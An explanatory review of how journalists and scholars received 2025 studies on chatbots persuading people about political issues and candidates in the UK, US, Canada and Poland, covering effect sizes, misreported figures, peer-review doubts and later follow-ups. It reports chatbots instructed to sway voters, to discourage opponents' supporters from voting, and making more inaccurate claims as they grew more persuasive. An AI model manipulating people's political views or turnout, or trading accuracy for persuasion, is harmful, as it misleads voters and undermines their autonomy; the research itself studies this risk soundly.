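# How the Press and Researchers Received the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 Studies of AI Persuasion

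## The two studies compared

On 4 December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a paper reporting large experiments on using chatbots to shift people's opinions of policies or candidates. The chatbots ran on large language models, AI systems trained on text that produce replies in conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in *Science*, investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive on British political issues. It came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, and its university partners. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in *Nature*, studied elections, using chatbots to argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Hause Lin and David Rand co-wrote both papers. The methods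 are similar enough to invite comparison, but the two teams measured effects against different baselines, so the same number does not represent the same effect in both papers.

### The procedure and the scale

Participants in both studies followed the same steps. They first gave a rating from 0 to 100. In the Science study, they rated their agreement with a political statement. In the Nature study's American experiment, they rated their preference between two candidates, from 0 for strong support for Kamala Harris to 100 for strong support for Donald Trump. They then wrote a few sentences explaining their view, had a text conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to persuade them, and gave the same rating again.

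British participants had to complete at least two turns of conversation and could take up to ten; they averaged seven turns over nine minutes. The American conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, then revealed in the debriefing that it had been instructed to persuade them. The summary on Nature Asia (2025), however, describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them.

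Suppose a hundred people rate a proposal at 50 on average before the chat and 60 after it, while a similar group that had no such chat stays at 50. The effect is 10 points, whether each of the hundred moved by 10 or twenty moved by 50 and the rest not at all. People can also move without changing sides. A Trump supporter who goes from 98 to 94 has moved four points and still supports Trump. A referee raised this point in the *Nature* peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, asking how many participants had crossed 50.

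The Science study is much larger than the one by Lin and colleagues. Its three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The journal corrected its description of the sample in February 2026. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 factual claims the models made. Lin and colleagues had 2,306 participants in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, plus 501 in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

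### How far opinions moved

Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and found that the average conversation moved opinion 9.4 points toward the chatbot's side. Reading a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than that.

The team also estimated what a determined campaigner could achieve. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of chatbot, instructions, training and personal data would work best, then measured the effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. Such people moved 15.2 points even in the average condition. The estimate rests on only 500 of some 91,000 conversations, and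 the team did not test the combination predicted to work best in a separate experiment.

The American experiment had no neutral control group. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a pro-Harris or a pro-Trump chatbot, and the two groups ended 2.9 points apart. A gap like this combines two shifts in opposite directions. In Canada, people who heard the case for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and people who heard the case for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, ended 10.0 points apart. Compared with their own first ratings, though, they had moved 4.6 points toward Carney and 5.2 toward Poilievre. In Poland the gap was 9.9 points, with shifts of 5.2 toward the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski and 5.2 toward the conservative Karol Nawrocki. The closest counterpart to the British 9.4 is therefore about 5, and even that comparison is rough because before-and-after shifts are not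 measured against an untreated group.

The clearest figures for the American effect in each direction are for vote intentions. The share of participants who would vote for Harris was 2.1 percentage points higher after they talked with the pro-Harris chatbot than before, and the share for Trump was 1.4 percentage points higher after the pro-Trump chatbot. These are shares of people, not points on the 0–100 scale. Secondary accounts quote larger shifts on that scale, but only for each candidate's opponents. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* and Polskie Radio both report a shift of 3.9 points toward Harris among likely Trump voters. Among likely Harris voters, 404 Media reports a shift of 1.51 points toward Trump, while Polskie Radio, citing the co-author Gabriela Czarnek, reports 2.3.

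The comparison with political advertising is based on these shifts. The researchers put the effect at roughly four times that of the video advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 American elections, and 404 Media applies that multiple to the 3.9-point shift. That implies about one point for an advertisement, which would make the shift toward Trump equal to one and a half to a little over two advertisements, depending on which account is right. *AI chatbots can sway voters more traditional political ads*, in Science in Poland, quotes the researchers as claiming the advantage for conversations about specific political issues. Their regression supports that distinction, since the gap between the Harris and Trump groups works out at about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and about 2 when it was about a candidate's character. Either way, the comparison is between a video and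 an eight-minute conversation on a subject the voter had picked as most important.

Lin and colleagues also instructed the American chatbots to influence turnout. The chatbots encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and gave the other side's supporters reasons to abstain, such as the small chance that one vote would decide the election. The encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, but the discouragement had no detectable effect.

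Opinions moved much further in Massachusetts. The researchers gave people with strong views on the psychedelics measure either a chatbot that argued against their position or a control chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents of the measure ended 14.8 points more favourable to it than the control group, and strong supporters ended 5.6 points less favourable. Participants without strong views heard a case for voting either yes or no, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart. The groups were small, so the true effect on strong opponents could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Still, the contrast with the presidential race fits earlier research, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

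### What made a chatbot more persuasive

The British experiments varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person. Size here means the computing power used in initial training. Each tenfold increase was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. The researchers found this relation among models they had given identical further training, but could not establish it among commercial models, which each developer had trained further in its own way. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

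That finishing stage, called post-training, is further training after a model has learned from bulk text. The team tried two kinds aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most successful conversations had no measurable effect on persuasiveness. Using a reward model, a second system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift opinion most, did increase it. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points on average to the two open models tested. According to the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. The paper's headline figure for post-training, a gain of up to 51%, is a relative increase of this kind, from a modest base. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from the same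 method.

The chatbot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers wrote eight prompts, most of them based on theories of persuasion. One told the chatbot to tell stories, another to appeal to the listener's moral values, and another to draw out the listener's views before arguing, a technique campaigners call deep canvassing. The most effective prompt simply told the chatbot to supply facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which is the 27% gain the paper reports. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction.

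Personalisation, the tailoring of arguments to what is known about the listener, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The team tested three forms of it, the most detailed of which used the participant's age, gender, party, ideology and own explanation of their view. In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues likewise found that the chatbot was not significantly less persuasive when they told it to ignore the individual and make a general case.

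Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across all conditions, density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among commercial models. This evidence is strong but indirect, because the researchers randomized the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change a chatbot's tone and structure.

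Lin and colleagues instead told chatbots not to use facts. The Canadian gap shrank from 10.0 points to about 4.2, and the Polish gap from 9.9 to about 2.2. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot even moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points toward his rival. This was a direct manipulation, which the British analysis of density lacks, but the same instructions also ruled out rational argument, counterevidence and critical thinking. The test shows that a chatbot limited to metaphor and encouragement loses more than half its effect, but it cannot separate the loss due to missing facts from the loss due to missing reasoning.

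### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score every checkable claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. In a validation sample, its scores correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate. The share of accurate claims tended to be lower where the chatbots were more persuasive. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The 500 most persuasive conversations averaged 22.5 chatbot claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study.

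When the researchers instructed a large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so this trade-off does not mean that falsehoods persuade better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* (2025) suggests that the trade-off may arise because a model pressed for ever more claims uses up the reliable ones and falls back on weaker material. AISI presents this as a matter for further research.

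In the election experiments, the chatbots' accuracy differed by the candidate they supported. The American chatbot arguing for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on a 0–100 accuracy scale than the one arguing for Harris, although both were told to stick to facts. Under the standard instructions, the chatbots for Poilievre and Nawrocki also scored below their rivals, by about 2 points in Canada and 6 in Poland, but they persuaded people about as much. To check whether the American result was specific to one system, Lin and colleagues had twelve other models answer the opening messages of 400 participants, and found a similar asymmetry.

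The scorer was an AI model made by the search company Perplexity, so its scores could obviously be politically biased. On a separate set of news articles, its ratings agreed with professional fact-checkers better than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. A panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also endorsed, on average, each of the 80 evaluations it was shown. These are good checks on bias, but they don't show whether every passage was a factual claim, a problem a referee had raised. The model gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to another praising Trump's integrity, in the first case chiefly because it was subjective. The Massachusetts experiment, which had no candidates to praise, showed no significant difference in accuracy between the two sides.

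### What remained after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again after a month. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

The corresponding figure for the American election experiment, more than a month later, is 34%, but it comes from a different calculation. Lin and colleagues used each person's immediate change to predict their change at follow-up. If the 16% of participants who did not return had all reverted to their original views, the figure would fall to 25%. A direct comparison of the Harris and Trump groups at follow-up gives a similar 26%, or about three-quarters of a point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to the smaller sample and the smaller effect, and their simulations confirm the loss of statistical power. One difference did remain in the direct comparison,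 where the pro-Harris group was still 3 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Harris. The American evidence for lasting change in candidate preference is weaker than the British evidence for lasting change on issues.

The table puts the designs side by side. Effects in the two columns are comparable only after allowing for the difference in comparison groups.

| | Science study | Nature study |
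|---|---|---|
| Subject | 707 political issues | Candidates in three elections; one ballot measure |
| Countries | United Kingdom | United States, Canada, Poland |
| Comparison group | People who had no persuasive conversation | People who talked with the rival candidate's chatbot; for strong views on the ballot measure, a chatbot on cats and dogs |
| Models | 19, from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | GPT-4o with web search (US presidential race); GPT, DeepSeek and Llama (Canada); GPT and DeepSeek (Poland) |
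| Main effect | 9.4 points against the control group | Gaps between opposing groups of 2.9 (US), 10.0 (Canada) and 9.9 points (Poland); about 5 points each way in the last two |
| Follow-up | One month: 36–42% of the effect left | Over a month, US presidential race only: 34% by regression; direct comparison of preferences not significant |
| Accuracy | Tended to fall as persuasiveness rose | Lower for chatbots backing right-leaning candidates |

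## How the press reported the findings

Most outlets covered the two papers in a single story. Reporters agreed on the main result, that a few minutes with a chatbot can shift political opinions, but led with different parts of it. Most of their mistakes were about numbers, and the most widespread one came from the Science paper and its publicity.

### What the coverage emphasised

The Guardian's *AI sways political opinions using false facts* (Milmo, 2025) led by attributing the findings to AISI, the government institute behind the research, and put the chatbots' inaccurate claims in its first sentence. NBC News also led with the inaccurate claims, in the story on which the research blog beSpacific based its post *AI chatbots used inaccurate information to change people's political opinions*. MIT Technology Review led with the comparison to political advertising, as did the German site heise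 online in *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* emphasized the chatbots' persuasive power, although Rand told the magazine that the American shift was "not a huge effect". The excitement came partly from the researchers themselves. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (2025) quoted the Science study's lead author, Kobi Hackenburg, on the "remarkable persuasive power" of these systems, and NBC News repeated the phrase.

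Ars Technica stressed how far the chatbots fell short of "superhuman" persuasion. That framing is now out of date, because an effect that is modest in points can still be larger than an expert achieves. The Science study did not compare chatbots with skilled human persuaders, as the NBC story on beSpacific noted. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison and found the AI systems reliably more persuasive than the experts, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This held even when the humans chose their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000 bonuses.

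Opinion writers were more interested in how campaigns might use the technology. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, noted that campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 cycle and argued that cheap chatbots would help those with less money to compete. They listed personalised engagement as one of the advantages, though personalisation never increased persuasion by more than a point in the British experiments.

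A Bloomberg Opinion column, reprinted in Malaysia's The Star as *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*, was gloomier. The columnist compared the chatbots' method to the Gish gallop, a debating tactic in which a speaker makes claims faster than an opponent can rebut them. The columnist estimated that a moderately resourced campaign could build such a system in a few weeks for about $50,000 of computing, but doubted that voters would talk to it for long, noting that the researchers had to pay their participants. The columnist also described a 200-word written message as not particularly persuasive, but in the experiments such a message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. A campaign that could not get voters to chat could therefore send them written messages instead.

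The publicity included doubts about real-world use from the start. AISI wrote that it was unclear how far people would enter such conversations voluntarily outside a survey experiment, and that there was little evidence of anyone using these systems for malicious persuasion at scale. The *Nature* press summary on Nature Asia gave a similar warning about real political environments. The New York Times article *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) quoted an outside scholar who expected it to be very hard to get people to engage with the chatbots at all. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* repeated the quotation. Bailey and Torres gave no such warning and called the effects "measurable and durable", although an American follow-up could not clearly detect a lasting difference in candidate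 preference.

### How many people took part

Most reports, including those in *Scientific American*, *Science News*, *404 Media* and *Smithsonian* magazine, said the *Science* study had nearly 77,000 participants. Milmo and *The Star* said nearly 80,000. On 4 February 2026, *Science* published a correction clarifying that 42,357 people had given 76,977 responses. The study's conclusions did not change.

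The paper described its sample incorrectly and the publicity repeated the error, so reporters could hardly have caught it. Beckwith's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, put the number of participants at nearly 77,000 (*Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*). The Oxford Internet Institute used the same figure, and AISI wrote of "over 76,000 participants".

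The average person therefore contributed about 1.8 responses. Researchers learn less about the public from a second response by the same person than from a first response by someone new, so the original figure overstated how broad the sample was. The study was still very large, with more than six times as many people as all the experiments in the Nature paper combined. Later writing has been more careful. An essay by the Oxford academic Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of participants at more than 42,000, and the 2026 comparison with human experts reports both totals, 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people.

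### Points on a scale and changed votes

A four-point shift on a 100-point scale is easily mistaken for 4% of voters changing sides. In *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*, published on the technology site Futurism, Wilkins wrote that chatbots could persuade roughly one person in 25, or 4% of everyone in the study, to change their vote. Wilkins, who credited The Washington Post with the story, gave the rate as one in 21 for the pro-Harris chatbot and one in 35 for the pro-Trump one.

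These figures may come from a count of people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, which a *Nature* referee had asked for, rather than from a misreading of the scale. Myers and Rosenbluth also gave one in 25 for the United States, and roughly one in ten for Canada and Poland, but they described people who went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting that candidate. If the figures do come from that count, it may cover only people who began on the other side, and one in 25 of them would be a much smaller share of all participants.

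Lin and colleagues measured gains in vote intention of 2.1 percentage points for Harris (plausible range 1.2 to 3.1) and 1.4 points for Trump (0.6 to 2.3). These are net gains of about one person in 47 for Harris and one in 71 for Trump.

Not all of these people had changed sides. The gain was about as large among a candidate's existing supporters as among the opponent's. The researchers' explanation is that the chatbots won over some opponents and made some supporters more likely to vote. The analysis was exploratory, and because the figures are net, more people may have switched in each direction than they indicate. The figures do show that Futurism's 4% is not the share of votes a candidate gained. Science News was more accurate in reporting that the American chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

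Vote intention rose more in Canada, by 5.0 percentage points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre under the standard instructions. In Poland, people who talked with the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot were 9.5 percentage points more likely to choose Trzaskowski than people who talked with the rival chatbot. The equivalent gap for Nawrocki was 6.3 points. The newspaper's figure of one in ten is close to most of the gaps between groups in those two countries, but higher than the gain from either Canadian chatbot on its own.

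Loose wording made the confusion more likely. Rand described movement on the preference scale to Scientific American as "a couple of percentage points". Waldron (2026) likewise wrote in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that opposition voters' preferences moved by 10 percentage points or more. heise online reported that more people change their minds after talking with a chatbot than after seeing an advertisement, which an average shift cannot establish. The German article also listed Great Britain among the countries with pre-election experiments and left out Canada. Simon explained the British result better by comparing it to a drinker who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

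Press reports also differed on what the ten-point figure for Canada and Poland measured. Bailey and Torres wrote that the chatbots shifted participants there by about 10 points, but that was the gap between the rival groups, about twice the average shift. Science News and Waldron applied the figure only to people who heard the case for the candidate they liked less. Their version is compatible with an average shift of about 5 points, because committed supporters have little room to move further toward their own candidate. If they barely moved and opponents moved about 10 points, the average would be about 5.

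The Star reported that chatbots were ten times as effective as television advertisements and other traditional media, but the researchers' own multiple was about four. The columnist may have turned a ten-point shift into a ratio. The advantage looks smaller still for policy issues. Smithsonian magazine reported that professionally produced video advertisements on such issues typically move viewers about 4.5 points. It gave a figure of 10 to 14 points for the psychedelics experiment, which makes the chatbots two to three times as effective.

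### Which American voters moved further

Science News reported that Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump after talking with a pro-Trump chatbot, while Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. In nearly every other account, Trump voters moved more. Bailey and Torres, 404 Media and the right-wing news site Breitbart all reported that Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris, and Smithsonian magazine reported shifts of almost four points among Trump supporters and more than two among Harris supporters.

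Science News appears to have swapped the two groups, since it gives the same two numbers as Polskie Radio in the opposite order. The vote-choice results also support the version most outlets reported, because Harris gained more than Trump. The error seems to have originated with Science News, and Smithsonian, which took a quotation from the same article, did not repeat it. 404 Media's lower figure for Harris voters remains unexplained.

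The pro-Trump chatbot was much less accurate than the other chatbot, and it was also less effective at persuading voters who opposed its candidate. Because Science News reversed the groups, its readers would conclude that the less accurate chatbot was the more persuasive one, and might suspect that its inaccuracies helped.

### Whether falsehoods did the persuading

Some reports treated the link between inaccuracy and persuasion as more than a suspicion. NBC News, as quoted by beSpacific, said chatbots are "particularly persuasive when they use inaccurate information". The Guardian said in its print headline that AI sways opinions "using false facts", but Milmo made the narrower point beneath it that the most persuasive models also delivered a good deal of inaccurate information.

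The Science study found the narrower version, and AISI wrote in its post that the findings "do not imply that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones".

NBC and the Guardian, or their headline writers, introduced the mistake themselves. The paper described the most persuasive "models and prompting strategies" as the least accurate, and the NBC story quoted that sentence further down. LSE's press release, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), said that the most persuasive *arguments* tended to be the least accurate, which is a claim about individual arguments that the study did not test. But LSE published it on 9 December, after both news stories had appeared.

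Other writers made the weaker claim that accuracy made no difference. Bailey and Torres wrote that dense claims worked "regardless of whether the facts were accurate", and Wilkins wrote that false information swayed voters as much as factual information. According to the subheading in Science News, chatbots were equally persuasive whether they lied or told the truth. This was a reasonable guess in December 2025, but the studies had not established it, since neither had tested true claims against false ones.

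A later experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, gives the guess some support. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief. Arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage, although it produced more of the large changes in belief. When the researchers told the model to provide only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Falsehoods may therefore be no more persuasive in themselves than the truth, but a chatbot has trouble arguing for a false claim without them.

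Several outlets passed on the researchers' caution. 404 Media quoted Rand as saying, "It is not the case that misleading information is more persuasive", and Science News printed a similar remark beneath its subheading. The trade site DIGIT garbled AISI's caveat, writing that the findings do not imply inaccurate claims are more persuasive than "false claims".

### The accuracy gap between left and right

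The most politically awkward finding was that chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, and outlets covered it unevenly. Rand told Scientific American that these chatbots, especially the pro-Trump one, made "way more inaccurate claims". The magazine added that the pattern held across countries, which was correct, but the gap was far smaller in Poland and Canada than in the United States. Myers and Rosenbluth explained that the researchers had checked the claims with an AI tool, a useful detail for sceptical readers.

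Bailey and Torres did not mention the gap, and warned only in general terms about chatbots trained on "biased or inaccurate data". Their omission is weak evidence of political bias, because Smithsonian magazine and The Star left the gap out too. Science News gave it the most weight. It described the right-leaning chatbots' errors as politically biased fabrications and linked them to a warning in a *Science* commentary about a threat to democratic legitimacy. Smithsonian quoted a passage from the same commentary about AI misinformation in politics generally.

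404 Media offered an explanation for the pro-Trump chatbot's lower accuracy: models learn from the internet, where people on the right tend to share more inaccurate information, so the models would pick up the same bias. Rand had stated this conditionally to the site, and the experiments did not examine training data. Scientific American and Bailey and Torres both made the difference harder to understand by writing that the researchers had *trained* the American chatbots to favour a candidate. The researchers had used the same commercial model for both sides and changed only its instructions, so separate training could not explain the difference in accuracy.

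## What other scholars said about the evidence

Scholars outside the two teams mostly accepted that the chatbots had moved opinion inside the experiments, but they questioned whether the results would hold in other settings, such as a real campaign. The most detailed record of these doubts is the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the election paper, which contains the referees' reports and the replies of Lin and colleagues. The first submission covered only the United States. The team ran the Canadian and Polish experiments during the review, partly to answer a referee who found the evidence narrow.

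Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, signed their reports and later wrote *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the journal's commentary on the paper. Its favourable verdict is therefore not independent of the peer review.

### Who took part and what they knew

One referee pointed out that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot, on a survey platform where they expect to complete a task, may be more open to new arguments than voters in general. Lin and colleagues conceded this and added a warning to the paper that people who opt in to studies of AI may show larger effects than those who don't. They could partly check this by comparing participants. Effects were larger among participants who trusted AI more and smaller among those more involved in politics, but remained significant even at low trust or high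 involvement. Regular use of chatbots made no clear difference in Canada or Poland. Because all the participants had agreed to take part, these comparisons are only indirect evidence about people who would refuse.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, added that the researchers had paid the British participants and briefed them beforehand, unlike a real campaign. The effect of a briefing depends on its content. Lin and colleagues had described the AI to the Americans as neutral, which gave them no reason to be wary. A chatbot that announced it was campaigning might be less persuasive. Lin and colleagues cited two working papers in which presenting the persuader as an AI or as a human made no significant difference, but knowing that a persuader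 is an AI is different from knowing that it works for a campaign.

Another referee worried about dropout, since people who stay in a conversation with an AI may be the ones who like AI. Of 2,457 Americans who finished the opening questions, 151 (6%) did not complete the study. The platform had not saved partial conversations, so the researchers could not see where people had quit. Dropout was similar in the Harris and Trump groups, so it did not make them lopsided, but the people who left may still have been harder to persuade. This hardly matters with so few missing, because if all 151 had stayed and not changed their views at all, the gap between the groups would have been about 2.7 points instead of 2.9.

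### Small shifts on a scale

The referee who raised opt-in bias also thought it could be an overreach to infer influence on elections from shifts of two or three points on a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues pointed to the gains in vote intention, which were about 2 percentage points in the United States and larger in Canada and Poland. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimated in their commentary that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

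As referees, the same two scholars had criticised the scale for setting Harris against Trump. They said a score of 50 could mean that someone liked both, disliked both or did not care, and that forcing the contrast might have inflated the effect. The authors replied that answers to their vote question, which also offered third candidates and abstention, had shifted to a similar degree. This is a good answer on inflation, but it does not clarify what a score of 50 means.

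The first referee objected that a paper with dozens of analyses will produce some false positives by chance. Lin and colleagues resisted at first, then added a statistical correction. The main results held, but one comparison, between strong supporters and strong opponents of the psychedelics measure, did not, and they removed a sentence speculating about it.

The referees' comments also changed the paper's tone. An early draft referred to a potential "grave threat to democracy". One referee suggested that readers might find polite and fairly accurate chatbots mildly reassuring, given the quality of cable news and social media. Nai and Vargiu thought the alarm did not match what the experiments had tested. The revised paper has "important role" in place of "threat".

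Other scholars were less troubled by the size of the effects. In remarks that Smithsonian magazine reprinted, Sacha Altay, who studies misinformation at the University of Zurich, said the effects were much bigger than those of classic campaigns and closer to those of experts talking with people one on one. Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, raised the question of misuse in Scientific American, asking how anyone would detect a model designed around an antidemocratic ideology.

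### Well-known candidates

*Science* published the British study with a commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, by Lisa Argyle, a political scientist at Purdue University (Argyle, 2025). She wrote that the weak American result was roughly what earlier research would predict. She argued that vote choice and other highly salient attitudes resist change, while opinions on less prominent policies are more flexible. She also noted that the chatbots improved opinions of a candidate only among people who had initially opposed that candidate. This may be partly because most initial supporters were already at or very near the end of the rating scale, as Lin and colleagues told the referees.

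When a referee asked why the effects were so much larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States, the authors offered several explanations. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris, and the United States has a two-party contest. The American chatbots also had to win over the other side's supporters while discouraging them from voting, which may have made their message less clear. Half the Americans discussed a candidate's character rather than policy, but this cannot explain much of the difference, because the effect was small even in the policy conversations. Familiarity with the candidates is a plausible explanation, but the experiments did not isolate its effect.

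### Fading effects and rival messages

Vargiu and Nai thought the American follow-up answered the suspicion that such shifts are volatile and inconsequential. They relied on the more favourable of the paper's two estimates, that a third of the effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the comparison with expert humans, reports a much longer follow-up. In September 2026 the team resurveyed 2,782 people who had discussed British policy issues, typically ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The team argues that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by participants saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. That argument is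 reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it cannot show how much of the original 12.9 was genuine.

Vargiu and Nai also warned that real political environments are full of contrasting messages, and that people can ignore any of them. The first referee had made a similar point about national elections, and the authors' vote-intention figures do not address it. If both campaigns reached the same voters with similar chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out, but none of these teams had two chatbots argue opposite sides of a question to the same person. The closest they came to a test was the American follow-up, which ran from 4 October to 2 November 2024, after participants had lived through weeks of a presidential campaign. Rival messages may partly explain why so little of the effect remained, but ordinary forgetting would produce the same result.

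Scholars disagree about which way the artificial setting biases the results. The first referee expected distraction, cynicism and reluctance to make persuasion weaker in real campaigns. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the measured effects are "likely conservative". He reasoned that real exposure to AI is continuous and cumulative, and that people may trust a system more when it is built into their search engine or messaging app.

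The referee and Quattrociocchi may both be right, because the referee was thinking of a single conversation and Quattrociocchi of many. For a single conversation the referee has the stronger case, since participants were paid, gave the chatbot their attention and heard no competing messages. There is very little evidence on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list such conversations as a topic for future research. An effect that shrinks by six-sevenths in ten months would need to be renewed regularly to build up.

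### From attitudes to actions

Gayo-Avello and the first referee both noted that neither December paper measured what people did afterwards. Lin and colleagues replied that they had deliberately avoided measuring this. They debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing real votes.

Petitions offer a way round this problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026), whose team included AISI researchers, reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to get them to sign a real petition on a cause such as electoral reform, nuclear disarmament or the treatment of mother pigs. A control group instead talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants counted as signatories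 only if they entered a name and email address on the petition form and submitted it.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, though the clicking result depended on a single petition about child poverty. The researchers reviewed earlier petition experiments and judged the effects of the conversations comparable to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing.

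This answers the objection that chatbots change only what people say. But the same experiments limit the Science study's account of how persuasion works. The researchers compared chatbots using different models or strategies, and those that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation, so these figures alone are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated.

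The results for the information strategy, the facts-and-evidence approach that had done best in the Science study, are more convincing because the researchers assigned it at random. It was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it did worst of the eight strategies on signing, which it raised by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across versions, how much participants said they had learned also closely tracked the changes in attitude (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not the changes in signing.

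Information density may therefore explain how chatbots change minds but not how they get people to act. The difference seems to lie partly in who responds. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the gains in signing came mainly from people who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. The petition result is better evidence that a chatbot could mobilise a candidate's existing supporters than that it could win votes from the other side. The researchers acknowledge that signing also takes little effort, and they paid everyone who took part.

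### Comparison with expert persuaders

Argyle judged AI to be "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader" on the average political issue. Argyle inferred this from the size and unevenness of the effects, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders directly in experiments they reported in June 2026. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

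| Persuader | Effect on agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

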